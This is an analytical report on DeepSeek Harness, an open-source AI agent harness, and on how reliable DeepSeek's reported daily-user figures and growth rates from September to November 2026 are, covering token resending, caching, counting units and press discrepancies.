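# DeepSeek Harness: daily-user growth from August to November 2026

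## What DeepSeek Harness is and the terms used to measure it

DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer, grew from about 271,000 daily users at the end of September 2026 to 1.54 million by November 4. The count is DeepSeek's own and covers users who connected to its servers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek’s AI Agent Platform Hits 1.54 Million Daily Users* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

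DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models, which are AI models that read and produce text. It became widely known outside China in January 2025 with a model called R1. The company lets others download its models and also runs them on its own servers for paying customers. Those customers mostly use the models through DeepSeek's official API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets their programs send requests to the models and get answers back. DeepSeek released Harness on August 13, 2026, alongside the finished version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its flagship model for agent work, according to i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime*.

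### How one task runs

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to open files or start programs. Developers call this software a harness. It gives the model tools, manages the text the model sees and runs its steps. In practice, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as files, a terminal or the web. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines the agent as the decision loop that the model drives, and the harness as the scaffold that supplies context, tools and a means of execution. People use both terms loosely, and Raschka also swaps them at times. Harness with a capital H is DeepSeek's product.

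DeepSeek's *Tool Calls*, a guide for programmers, gives a minimal example. A user asks about the weather in Hangzhou. The program sends the model this question and a description of one tool, a function that looks up the weather. The model returns the function's name with "Hangzhou" as the location. The model doesn't execute anything itself, so the program runs the function and sends the result, 24°C, back to the model. The model then writes a reply to the user, so answering one question takes two requests to the model.

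Most work for an agent is longer. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek正式开源Harness*, a launch report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gave the example of a user who hands Harness the folder of a software project. The agent reads the project's structure and documents, finds the relevant code, changes it and runs the tests, and if a test fails it works from the error message and tries again. Suppose the user asks for a bug to be fixed and the first repair fails. The exchange between harness and model could then run like this:

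| Request | New text the harness sends | What the model returns | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, list of tools, the user's message | A call to read the files | Reads them |
| 2 | Contents of the files | A call to change some lines | Edits the file |
| 3 | Confirmation of the edit | A call to run the tests | Runs them; one fails |
| 4 | The error message | A call to change the lines again | Edits the file |
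| 5 | Confirmation of the edit | A call to run the tests | Runs them; all pass |
| 6 | The test results | A message that the bug is fixed | Shows the message and stops |

The user typed one message and the harness sent six requests, a number nobody set beforehand. In the sample code that DeepSeek publishes for its API, the loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool call. GitHub documents that its own coding agent, Copilot CLI, works the same way. The software executes each tool call the model returns and queries the model again, and the model's output determines when to stop.

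The number of requests also depends on how the user has set Harness up. In Code mode, the model writes a short program that strings together several rounds of tool calls, so a single reply can set off a lot of work. Harness can also start subagents, which take on part of a task and send their own requests. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of users.

### Why the same text goes out again

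The table lists only the new text in each request. The real requests are much longer because DeepSeek's API is "stateless", meaning the server keeps no record of the conversation. In the example in DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation*, a user asks for the highest mountain in the world and then asks, "What is the second?" The second question makes sense only with the first question and its answer, so the program has to send them too, and it has to resend the whole conversation at every later turn. An agent's history is longer than a chat's because it contains whole files and error logs. When a request includes tools, the program must also send back the model's earlier reasoning in full, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

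DeepSeek measures all this text in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word, and DeepSeek also bills by the token. *Token 用量计算*, DeepSeek's guide to token use, gives a rule of thumb of about 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. A page of 2,000 English characters is therefore roughly 600 tokens, though the exact number varies by model.

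Some invented but plausible numbers show how quickly resending adds up. Say a task begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, each tool result adds 2,000 more, and the task takes 20 requests. (The model's own short messages are small enough to leave out.) The first request contains 10,000 tokens and the twentieth contains 48,000. The total input is

20 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 580,000 tokens,

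although the task involved only 48,000 tokens of different text. If the same task ran to 40 requests, the total would be 1.96 million, more than three times as much for twice the steps.

Most of that repeated text takes little computation, because DeepSeek stores text that its servers have already processed. When a later request begins with the same text, the servers fetch the stored part instead of computing it again. Tokens fetched this way are called cached input. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, the match must start at the beginning of the request and cover a complete stored block. A conversation that grows only at its end fits this rule well. In the example above, all but the 48,000 new tokens, or about 92 percent of the input, could come from the cache.

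Real shares can be higher still. *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱*, on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), includes a reviewer's August test of V4 Pro inside Harness in which 99 percent of input came from the cache. The test covered one reviewer and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about the average user. DeepSeek promises only "best-effort" caching and clears unused text after a few hours to a few days, so someone who returns to a task a week later may pay full price for the first request. Harness also compresses long histories, which makes later requests shorter, but the rewritten portion no longer matches what the servers have stored.

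On August 16, before a price rise that DeepSeek had announced, a cached token cost 1/50 as much as a new input token on the company's flash model and 1/120 as much on its pro model, based on prices in noze's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026), a technical review of the code. A very large token total can therefore involve only a modest amount of new text and a modest bill.

### Plugins and the choice of models

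DeepSeek describes the design of Harness as "everything is a plugin", where a plugin is an add-on that supplies or replaces one function of a program. According to the team's launch announcement, carried in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek Harness 的开发者预览版（v0.1 版本）开放测试* (2026), developers can swap or recombine models, tools, skills, sessions, sandboxes, storage, loops, scheduling and the user interface. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which the agent's code runs, to limit the damage from mistakes. DeepSeek released the source code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice with it.

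A hypothetical case in 虎嗅's *DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, shows why swapping a part is useful. An insurance company wants an agent that analyses claims, but its IT department refuses because the agent's sandbox sits in the supplier's cloud and real customer records would leave the company's control. With Harness, the supplier could replace the sandbox with one inside the insurer's private cloud and keep the rest of the agent, though the model would also have to run in-house or on a service the insurer has approved. The case explains why the essay presents agent developers, corporate IT departments and system integrators as the main audience, and predicts that many people will use products built on Harness without ever hearing its name.

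Harness can add and remove plugins while it is running. This is difficult because a component that has been active usually leaves something behind, such as an open connection or a changed setting, and most software has to restart to clear it. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) reports that, of the 100 most-installed extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code, 87 can't be removed without restarting the process that hosts all extensions. For an agent in the middle of a job, a restart can mean losing its working state. The paper, by researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek, develops the theory behind Cordis, the plugin framework Harness is built on. In Cordis, every change a plugin makes comes with an instruction for undoing it, which the framework carries out when the plugin is removed. Each plugin also declares what it needs from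 other plugins, and Cordis switches it on or off as those plugins become available or unavailable.

The slogan overstates things a little. Harness's documentation in mid-August listed 56 services, and noze counted 26 that DeepSeek marked as intended extension points and 29 that it marked as core. The last was the agent loop, the cycle in the table above, which a developer can replace by changing an entry in a configuration file. The openness also creates a risk, because a plugin may read company data or run code. In August the documentation described no central registry or signing system that would let users check where a plugin came from.

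Users can also replace the model, which matters most for interpreting the user figures. 虎嗅 reported that the settings page lets users connect Harness to DeepSeek's official API, Anthropic, OpenAI, a company's internal gateway, or any server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. People who run a model on their own machines can use the last option, but they need separate software to run it, because Harness had no built-in way to do so when noze searched the code. Sessions can stay on the user's computer, and usage reporting is off by default. Someone who uses Harness only with an Anthropic model therefore leaves no automatic record on DeepSeek's servers and is not counted in DeepSeek's daily figure, which covers only users of the official API.

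### Daily users, monthly users and averages

Daily active users (DAU) is the number of distinct users that a company counts as active on one day. A user who sends 500 requests that day still counts once. The company decides what makes a user active. This may be opening the app for one product and sending a request for another, so two DAU figures can measure different things.

Monthly active users (MAU) is the number of distinct users active at least once in a month. It is at least as large as the DAU of any day in that month, since it includes everyone active that day, and it is usually much larger. If 100 people use a program on Monday and 100 other people use it on Tuesday, the DAU is 100 on both days and the MAU is at least 200. Comparing one product's DAU with another's MAU therefore makes the first product look smaller than it is.

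DAU varies from day to day, and many work tools have fewer users at weekends. A seven-day average smooths this out by taking the mean of the figures for a date and the six days before it. If a program has 10 users a day for six days and 24 on the seventh, the average for the seventh day is (6 × 10 + 24) ÷ 7 = 12, half of that day's count. When a program is growing fast, the average lags behind the latest daily count. The 271,000 that DeepSeek gave for September 30 is a seven-day average, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness首次披露*.

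## What DeepSeek announced and how it counted a daily user

The Harness team published its first user figures, in Chinese, on the evening of November 5, 2026, twelve weeks after the launch. *DeepSeek Harness 官宣日活达154万，日消耗92 万亿Token* (刘, 2026) reported the main numbers on the business news site 第一财经 (Yicai) before eleven that night. DeepSeek repeated the news on X on Sunday, November 8, according to *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Bloomberg then covered the news, and Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's story on November 9.

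The team wrote the Chinese post as an update on the product and its community. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness：日活跃用户达 154 万、日消耗 Token 约 92 万亿*, reported that the team also used the post to announce a planned support scheme for plugin authors and to invite start-ups and larger companies to connect their products to Harness. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to show plugin authors and companies a large audience. It also chose which numbers to publish and when, though that doesn't make them wrong.

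DeepSeek gave daily-user figures for three dates. 钛媒体 and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* both reported all three figures but differ on the period the last one covers.

| Date | Daily users | Period in 钛媒体's report | Period in Yicai Global's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 | 271,000 | Seven-day average | Week ended September 30 |
| October 7 | 429,000 | No separate label | Week ended October 7 |
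| November 4 | 1.54 million | Single day | Week ended November 4 |

### One day or one week

Comparing 1.54 million users on a single day with an average of 271,000 would overstate the growth somewhat, because an average lags behind the daily count when usage is rising fast.

钛媒体 used the Chinese term for "single day" when it gave the November 4 figure. Its next sentence is less clear, because it labelled the September figure a seven-day daily average and then gave the October 7 and November 4 figures as if all three belonged to one series. Yicai Global wrote that Harness had 1.54 million daily users "over the week ended Nov. 4". It called them daily active users, so it presumably meant the average of seven daily counts, not the number of different people who used Harness that week.

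The other Chinese reports don't settle the matter. 杨, 刘 (who works for the same news organisation as Yicai Global) and *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), all use the phrase "as of November 4", which fits both readings. 杨 and 凤凰网 both reproduced images from DeepSeek's post but gave only the November figure in their text. The earlier figures may therefore have come from a chart with its own label, which reporters could easily have applied in different ways.

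The dates also give little indication of whether the figures are weekly averages or single-day counts. All three were Wednesdays, which fits a series of weekly averages ending on that day. But November 4 was also the last complete day before the post, so a team that wanted its newest daily count would have picked the same date.

The single-day reading seems somewhat more likely. A reporter shortening a post can easily apply "seven-day average" to one figure too many, but is less likely to add "single day" by accident. This is only a judgement about how reporters work, so it doesn't settle the conflict.

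The dispute could shift the November figure by perhaps a tenth or a little more, which is small compared with the rise from 271,000. This rough estimate assumes that the number of users rose by a steady 4 percent a day, which is close to the pace the published figures imply. If 1.54 million people used Harness on November 4, about 1.22 million used it six days before, and the average for the week would be about 1.37 million, or 11 percent below the figure for the last day. The average would be lower still if fewer people used Harness at the weekend.

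The averaging also affects the starting figure of 271,000 daily users. Bloomberg's story, as Deccan Chronicle carried it, placed that figure right after the release of the desktop version. The desktop version came out on September 29, but a seven-day average for September 30 begins on September 24. Five of the seven days came before the release, so the figure mostly describes Harness without the desktop version. The count for September 30 alone may have been higher, but DeepSeek has not disclosed it.

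### What reaches DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek counted only users of its official API, and 凤凰网 pointed out that the same limit applies to the total of about 92 trillion tokens a day. Bloomberg described the count as the number of users connecting to DeepSeek's own servers. The two descriptions probably mean the same thing in practice, since the official API runs on those servers, but the Chinese wording is narrower because it excludes anyone whose copy of the program contacted the servers only to check for an update or send an error report.

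The API cannot register any use of Harness until Harness sends a request to a model. According to the README file included with the source code, the command that starts Harness's web interface makes it available at 127.0.0.1, an address that always refers to the user's own computer. The interface appears in a browser, but its pages come from that computer, so someone could open it and read through last week's session without sending anything to the API.

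This would mean that an active user of Harness is someone who used the agent at least once that day, or whose copy ran automatically. That is a stricter test than opening an app. This definition is an inference, because DeepSeek has not disclosed how much activity it requires. The threshold could be one request, one completed answer or something higher.

By default, Harness sends requests for DeepSeek's models to api.deepseek.com, as noze found in the code. Each request contains the conversation, the tool descriptions and an API key, which is secret text that identifies the customer account to charge. The server can record when each request arrived and its IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection it came from.

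The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company's privacy policy on two further kinds of data it holds about its customers in general. DeepSeek estimates people's location from their IP addresses, for security, and keeps order and transaction records for paid services. It could in principle use such data to work out that two accounts belong to the same person, but it has not disclosed whether it did so for the Harness count.

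DeepSeek's *Data Processing Statement* (2026) says that conversations, records of tool calls, file paths and results stay on users' devices by default. DeepSeek can keep that promise and still count users, because anyone who chooses a DeepSeek model has to send its server the part of the conversation that the model needs. 虎嗅 noted that the official API receives only the text sent to it and the related technical data.

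### How DeepSeek might recognise Harness

The official API also serves many other programs, such as competing agents and software that customers wrote, so DeepSeek has to separate out Harness's requests before it can count Harness's users. It has not disclosed how it does this. Neither its *Data Processing Statement* nor its *Safe Use Policy*, a page of security advice and restrictions for Harness users, explains how the company counts them.

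Programs on the internet commonly identify themselves with a header, a short label attached to each request. If Harness does this, DeepSeek can count the accounts whose requests carry the label. This takes little effort and doesn't require inspecting what people write. But the count could be wrong, because anyone may publish a modified version of Harness that omits the label, and other programs could use the same label.

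DeepSeek could also look at the requests themselves, because Harness sends a recognisable set of tool descriptions. *DeepSeek Harness Monitoring*, a guide from the monitoring software company SigNoz, reports that the record of one short exchange took up 6,350 bytes without its content and 73,078 bytes with it. Most of the difference came from the full description of every registered tool, repeated for each call to the model. A server could easily spot such a list in a standard session, but it would have more trouble with Harness's Minimal mode, which according to DeepSeek keeps only a file editor and a shell tool, through which the model runs typed commands. Plugins can also change the list.

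DeepSeek has not disclosed whether its count includes people who use products built on Harness. For example, a software company might turn Harness into an agent for accountants and connect it to the official API. If requests from that agent still carry the Harness label, an automatic count would include the accountants as users unless DeepSeek filtered them out, even though they may never have heard of Harness. There are reasonable arguments for either choice.

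### Telemetry

Another way to count users is telemetry, or usage reporting, which Harness leaves off by default. According to SigNoz, if a user turns it on, Harness's built-in plugin sends the reports to DeepSeek. Socket's *dsh-observability*, a page about a community plugin for Harness, describes three settings that this plugin shares with the official one. The full setting exports every session as it happens, the feedback-only setting sends a session's log when the user records feedback, and the disabled setting sends nothing.

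A full report from the community plugin can contain the user's messages, command output and file contents, so people who work with confidential code have good reason to leave full reporting off.

DeepSeek therefore probably didn't use session telemetry to count the 1.54 million. If most people kept the default setting, DeepSeek would have received reports from only a minority of users. Telemetry would also have included people who use Harness with an Anthropic model or a model on their own machine, so DeepSeek would have had less reason to count only people using the official API. That restriction makes more sense if the company counted users from the API's records.

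However, DeepSeek writes in its *Data Processing Statement* that it "may report anonymized configuration information and project lists" to fix problems and improve the product, and that users can disable this. The wording suggests that this reporting is on by default, whereas session telemetry starts only when someone turns it on. These may be two separate systems. DeepSeek published the statement by August 13, and SigNoz's guide covers only versions below 0.2.0, so neither shows what the desktop release does by default.

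DeepSeek reported in its November announcement that about 60 percent of active users had made or installed at least one third-party plugin. This suggests that the company has some information about how people have set up their copies, because it could not have calculated that share from a list of accounts and request times alone. The figure might have come from the configuration reports, the tool descriptions inside requests or a survey. DeepSeek has not disclosed the source, or whether "active users" means the same group as in the daily count.

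### What counts as one user

After DeepSeek picks out a day's Harness requests, it still has to group them by user, because one turn can produce several. In an example SigNoz published, a single turn involved five rounds of reasoning by the model, nine tool calls and a subagent. The daily-user count depends on what DeepSeek groups the requests by.

Some invented cases show how far the options can diverge. Each row describes one day.

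| What happens | Users if DeepSeek counts accounts | Users if it counts keys | Users if it counts IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person works at the office and at home with the same key | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One person at home uses two keys from the same account | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One person at home uses a private account and a work account | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fifty employees in one office share a company key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

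Each column miscounts people in at least one row. DeepSeek has not disclosed which unit it used. Accounts are the most plausible, because DeepSeek already needs them for billing and "users of the official API" most naturally refers to account holders.

Counting installed copies would introduce a different error. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* recommends running Harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container, both closed-off environments inside a computer. People often delete these and create new ones. A developer who used five containers in a day could be counted as five installations, even if all five used the same account.

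DeepSeek also hasn't disclosed when its day starts and ends. If it ends at midnight in Beijing, which is 4 p.m. in London in winter, a Londoner who used Harness from 3 to 5 p.m. would count as active on two days. This wouldn't change a figure of 1.54 million much if most users live in China, but it is another reason companies' daily counts may differ slightly even when they follow similar rules.

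### People the count leaves out

The count most clearly omits people who use Harness only with other providers' models or local ones. Amplifying, a website that tracks AI coding agents, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the supported providers. i-SCOOP mentioned an early tester who connected Harness to local models on a machine with several graphics processors.

The count can miss even people who use Harness every day with one of DeepSeek's own models. Another company can download the model, run it on its own servers and sell access to it, and DeepSeek's figure could leave out that company's customers.

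Someone who uses several providers needs only one qualifying request a day to count as a daily user. A developer who did most of the day's work with an Anthropic model and sent one question to DeepSeek would count the same as someone who used DeepSeek's models all day. Harness can also hand parts of a task to two competing coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, although i-SCOOP reported that both options are off by default. A person who turned them on would still count as long as the main agent ran on the official API.

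Shared accounts also hide people from the count. Some companies send all their employees' requests through a gateway, which is a company server that checks requests and passes them on. If the gateway uses one DeepSeek account, a hundred employees may look like one customer. The requests might contain clues that they come from many people, but nothing in the announcement suggests that DeepSeek tries to tell those people apart.

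DeepSeek has published no estimate of how many users it doesn't count, and it may be unable to make a good one. Uncounted users are probably fewer than official users because Harness's default settings favour DeepSeek's API. But Harness attracts people who like to replace its parts, including the model.

### What could inflate the count

Multiple accounts are the simplest source of overcounting. If DeepSeek counts accounts, someone who uses both a private account and an employer's account on the same day counts as two daily users. The effect is probably modest, since most people have little reason to switch between paid accounts within a day, but DeepSeek has given no figure for it.

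Automatic work could affect the count more. DeepSeek lists scheduling among Harness's functions. A user might set up the agent on Monday to summarise new emails every morning at eight, leave the computer on and not touch Harness again that week. The agent would still send requests every day. If requests from scheduled tasks count as activity, the daily count would include a real customer on all seven days, even though that person used Harness only on Monday.

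Long tasks can have a similar effect. 凤凰网's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026), a later report that drew on Bloomberg's, described agents that work for hours with very little human involvement. A task that runs from late Tuesday evening to early Wednesday morning produces requests on both dates. Another program can also run Harness without a visible interface. A company could have it check every change to its software automatically, and the account would then be active on any day someone changed the software, even if no employee opened Harness.

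This kind of activity may grow. On October 31 the Harness team published a technical article on what it calls "super-agents", according to Yicai Global. The team argued that an agent should exist continuously, remember its earlier work and pursue several complex tasks at once, instead of being tied to a single session that a person starts by hand. If people adopt such agents, a daily count based on requests will depend less on who sat down at a computer that day. But the article described a design, and is not evidence that many users were running Harness this way by November 4.

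Whether all these errors make 1.54 million too high or too low is unclear, because they push in opposite directions. An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose 1,000 people use Harness on a certain day, and DeepSeek counts every account that sends at least one request:

- 200 people use only other companies' models or local ones, so they add nothing to the count.
- 100 people share 10 company accounts, which add 10.
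- 700 people have their own DeepSeek accounts, and 50 of them also use a second one. They add 750.
- 80 further accounts are active only because of scheduled tasks, and these add 80.

DeepSeek would report 840 daily users, 16 percent fewer than the 1,000 people who used the program. If 300 accounts instead of 80 had been active only because of scheduled tasks, it would report 1,060. DeepSeek has not disclosed the real proportions, so nobody outside the company can say which case is closer.

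The counting errors affect the growth rate less than the number of daily users, provided that DeepSeek applied the same rule throughout and people's habits stayed similar. If the count missed one person in five in both September and November, the ratio between the two months would still be right. But the desktop release may have changed the mix of habits, because it could have brought in people who keep the default model and have never managed an API key for anything else. In that case, the official API would cover a larger share of users in November than in September, and the figures would overstate Harness's overall growth.

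### Outside measurements

No outside body appears to have measured the same thing. Amplifying describes DeepSeek's figures as company-reported and not independently audited. An auditor would need the API's records, which DeepSeek holds.

As of November 8, Amplifying had recorded about 827,000 downloads of Harness in a week from npm, a public library from which developers install software. That is just over half of DeepSeek's figure for a single day, but the two numbers are compatible because a person can download a program once and use it for months, and the npm figure leaves out other ways of installing Harness. The npm figure can also overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

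Harness also had 277,376 stars on GitHub, where DeepSeek publishes the code, in the snapshot that Amplifying saved. noze had found 124,089 on August 16, three days after the launch. A star is a kind of public bookmark that people can give without installing the program, and it stays after they lose interest, so the total is a poor measure of how many people use Harness on a given day.

Amplifying can also look for traces of coding agents in public projects, where some agents' names appear beside the changes they made. It found none for Harness, which works under the developer's own identity, and warns against reading this as a sign of low use. The public evidence confirms that Harness attracted many developers, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.54 million daily users from, say, one million.

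## How fast daily use grew

Daily Harness users grew 5.7-fold in the five weeks from September 30 to November 4, 2026, doubling about every 14 days, if DeepSeek's three figures for users of its official API (271,000, 429,000 and 1.54 million) are accurate and comparable.

### Growth rates and doubling times

The growth factor is the later number of daily users divided by the earlier number. From September 30 to October 7 it was 429,000 ÷ 271,000 = 1.58, a rise of 58 percent in one week. From October 7 to November 4 it was 3.59, but that period lasted four weeks, so a fair comparison of the two periods requires a weekly rate.

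Daily users rose by 259 percent in those four weeks, equivalent to compound growth of 38 percent a week. Each week's rise builds on the one before, so the weekly growth factor is the fourth root of 3.59, or about 1.38. Dividing 259 percent by four gives about 65 percent, which is too high because four weeks of growth at that rate would have multiplied the users by 7.4.

The doubling time also assumes steady percentage growth. If a number grows from N₁ to N₂ in t days, its doubling time is

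t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂ ÷ N₁),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the whole period this is 35 × 0.693 ÷ 1.737 = 14.0 days. Put another way, growth by a factor of 5.7 amounts to about two and a half doublings, and 35 days divided by two and a half is 14.

| Period | Growth factor | Growth per week | Doubling time | Daily users added per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30 to October 7 | 1.58 | 58% | 10.6 days | 158,000 |
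| October 7 to November 4 | 3.59 | 38% | 15.2 days | 278,000 |
| Whole period | 5.68 | 42% | 14.0 days | 254,000 |

The weekly growth rate fell after the first week, but the number of users added each week rose because the later percentages applied to a larger base. A 58 percent rise from 271,000 users added 158,000, while a 38 percent rise from 1.1 million added more than 400,000.

DeepSeek published no figures for the weeks between October 7 and November 4, so the growth in that period could have taken many shapes. Two simple ones are a steady percentage and a steady number of users each week:

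| Date | Daily users if they grew 38% a week | Daily users if they grew by 278,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| October 7 | 429,000 | 429,000 |
| October 14 | 591,000 | 707,000 |
| October 21 | 813,000 | 985,000 |
| October 28 | 1,119,000 | 1,262,000 |
| November 4 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 |

Both columns fit everything DeepSeek published. If the harness had added the same number of daily users each week, its weekly growth rate would have fallen to 22 percent by the last week. "Doubling every 14 days" is therefore an average over the five weeks, and growth in early November may have been much slower.

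Holidays may also have distorted the figures. October 1 to 7 is China's National Day holiday. If many people didn't use work tools that week, the 429,000 figure understates normal use, and some of the growth after October 7 came from people returning to work. The September average may also be low because it includes the Mid-Autumn holiday of September 25 to 27.

Daily users can also rise because existing users open Harness more often. If 1,000 people each use it one day in five, an average of 200 are active each day. If the same people start using it four days in five, that average rises to 800 with no new users. A monthly figure would help separate more frequent use from growth in the number of people using Harness, but none of the reports on DeepSeek's announcement includes one.

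### If November 4 was a single day

钛媒体 reported 1.54 million as the count for one day, while Yicai Global reported it as a weekly average. If 钛媒体 is right, comparing the figure with September's seven-day average exaggerates the growth.

The size of the error depends on how fast use was growing. If it was growing 38 percent a week, a count of 1.54 million on November 4 would mean an average of about 1.35 million for the week. Daily users would then have grown fivefold since September 30 instead of 5.7-fold.

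This estimate is slightly circular, because the 38 percent came from comparing a figure that would be an average with a figure for a single day. A growth rate of 34 percent a week fits both figures and gives an average of about 1.37 million, the same as the rougher estimate from growth of 4 percent a day. Growth since September is still about fivefold.

The October 7 figure could also be a single-day count, since 钛媒体 used the words "seven-day average" only for the September figure. If so, growth did not slow after the first week. An average for September 24 to 30 best represents the middle of that week, September 27, which is ten days before October 7. Growth of 58 percent in ten days is 38 percent a week, the same rate as in the next four weeks.

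| Reading of the figures | Weekly growth up to October 7 | Weekly growth after October 7 | Doubling time for the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are seven-day averages | 58% | 38% | 14 days |
| Only the November figure is a single day | 58% | 34% | 15 days |
| The October and November figures are single days | 38% | 38% | 15 days |

The doubling time barely changes, so it is safe to say that the number of daily users doubled about every two weeks over the period. The slowdown is much less certain. However, the bottom row assumes smooth growth in late September, when the desktop release may have caused a sudden jump.

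### The September baseline

The average of 271,000 daily users mostly reflects use before the desktop release, which came late on September 29. A short news item from 第一财经, *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版正式发布* (2026), is timestamped 20:19. The average therefore includes only one full day, September 30, when the announced version was available.

Some people had the official desktop program before DeepSeek announced it. 机器之心 (2026), in *突发：DeepSeek Harness出桌面版了*, reported on the morning of September 25 that download links were circulating on social media. The outlet's staff installed the program and found that it worked. The baseline may therefore include some desktop users from its second day onwards. They were probably few compared with those who came after the announcement, but DeepSeek has published no number.

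A jump in use on September 30 could also have raised the average. If twice as many people used Harness that day as on each of the six days before, an average of 271,000 would mean about 237,000 users on each earlier day and 474,000 on September 30. Growth from the earlier days' level to 1.54 million would then be 6.5-fold, so the averaging can understate growth since the release as well as overstate it.

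### August and September

DeepSeek has not published a daily-user figure for any date between the launch on August 13 and the week that ended on September 30, when the harness had 271,000 daily users. It had no public users before the launch, so it gained an average of about 40,000 daily users a week over just under seven weeks. After October 7, the average weekly gain was roughly seven times that.

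The percentage growth rate may not have risen after the desktop release. If daily use had grown by 42 percent a week since the launch, Harness would have started with about 25,000 daily users on August 13, which is plausible for a product that drew so much attention. Use could also have jumped at the launch, fallen as people lost interest and then recovered. Without a figure from August or mid-September, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether growth sped up after the desktop release.

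GitHub stars give a rough idea of early interest. noze counted 124,089 on August 16, and *129K Stars for DeepSeek Harness* (Li, 2026) gave about 129,000 a day later. By August 31 there were 206,307, according to Enterprise DNA's *DeepSeek Harness is still accelerating, but the shine is wearing off*.

Enterprise DNA's figure of roughly 11,274 new stars a day is misleading because it is an average since the launch, and more than half of the stars arrived in the first three days. The average was about 5,500 a day between August 16 and August 31, and about 1,000 a day from then until the snapshot Amplifying published in November, which showed 277,376 stars. Daily users multiplied during part of that last period, so star growth is a poor measure of how daily use developed.

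Interest in August didn't necessarily turn into regular use. Enterprise DNA relayed complaints from developers who had tried Harness in real work, including a report that only 41 of 260 integrations worked. These complaints are second-hand, but they could explain why someone might star the project, try it once and leave.

Downloads from npm, the public library for developers, are somewhat closer to actual use. Socket's *@deepseek-ai/dsh*, a page about the package that starts Harness, showed 217,591 downloads a week around early September. Amplifying's figure for early November was 826,548, 3.8 times as many.

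This ratio probably doesn't give a reliable estimate of earlier daily use. Dividing 1.54 million by 3.8 gives about 405,000 daily users in early September, but DeepSeek's own average for the end of that month was only 271,000. Either use fell by a third during September or the relationship between downloads and users changed. The second seems more likely, because people who install the desktop version from DeepSeek's installers don't need npm. The downloads do suggest that developers' interest was still growing in the autumn, even as new stars became rarer.

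### Two growth figures in the press

Chang (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Harness active users quadruple as plugin ecosystem expands*, a report for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that daily users reached 1.54 million by November 4, "more than quadrupling in less than three months". This is true but understates the growth, because in the published figures daily users rose from 271,000 by a factor of 5.7 in five weeks.

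The 83 days from the launch to November 4 fit the phrase "less than three months". DeepSeek has published no starting figure for that period, and a growth multiple cannot be calculated from zero. If "more than quadrupling" means growth to between four and five times the starting figure, Harness would have started with between 308,000 and 385,000 daily users. It would then have had more daily users at some point in August than in late September. That is possible after a heavily publicised launch, but there is no evidence for it.

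A mix-up seems more likely. Bloomberg's story, which Deccan Chronicle carried on the same day as Chang's article, used the phrase "less than three months" next to the 1.54 million figure to describe the time since the launch. The growth claim may mistakenly use that period. The number four could come from the size of the increase, since going from 271,000 to 1.54 million adds 4.7 times the original number, making the total 5.7 times as large. 凤凰网 more accurately described the same growth as nearly sixfold in a little over a month.

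The other figure, a rise of 545 percent since the desktop release, could refer to daily users, tokens or both. It appears in DoNews's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，插件生态超3.5万个* (2026), in a sentence that gives the number of daily users, then the 92 trillion tokens a day, then the percentage. The article is a news flash with a disclaimer that an AI model generated the text.

A rise of 545 percent means the starting figure was multiplied by 6.45. If the rise refers to users, the starting figure was about 239,000, 12 percent below the published average of 271,000. DeepSeek could have started from a single day around the release instead of the seven-day average. If each of the six days up to September 29 had 239,000 users, September 30 would have needed about 464,000 to bring the average to 271,000. That would be a very large one-day jump, though not impossible, given that the next week's figure was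 429,000.

If the 545 percent refers to tokens, Harness users consumed about 14 trillion tokens a day at the time of the release. Token use would then have grown slightly faster than the number of users, raising the average user's consumption by around 14 percent. This reading fits the order of the sentence and doesn't require a jump on September 30.

The number may also have nothing to do with Harness. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, notes that DeepSeek published a theoretical "cost-profit ratio" of 545 percent in March 2025. DeepSeek calculated this ratio of profit to costs for a single day of its model service. A model writing a short text about DeepSeek could have attached this well-known percentage to the wrong subject.

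The 545 percent figure doesn't appear in the text of the fuller reports by 杨 and 凤凰网, or in the reports by 刘, 钛媒体 and Yicai Global. It could come from a chart in DeepSeek's post. It can't be used as a growth rate for daily users unless the post shows what it measures. The published figures give a rise of 468 percent.

### After November 4

The November 4 figure appears to be DeepSeek's latest. Zhang reported that the company repeated it on X on November 8, and Amplifying's November 9 summary lists no newer figure.

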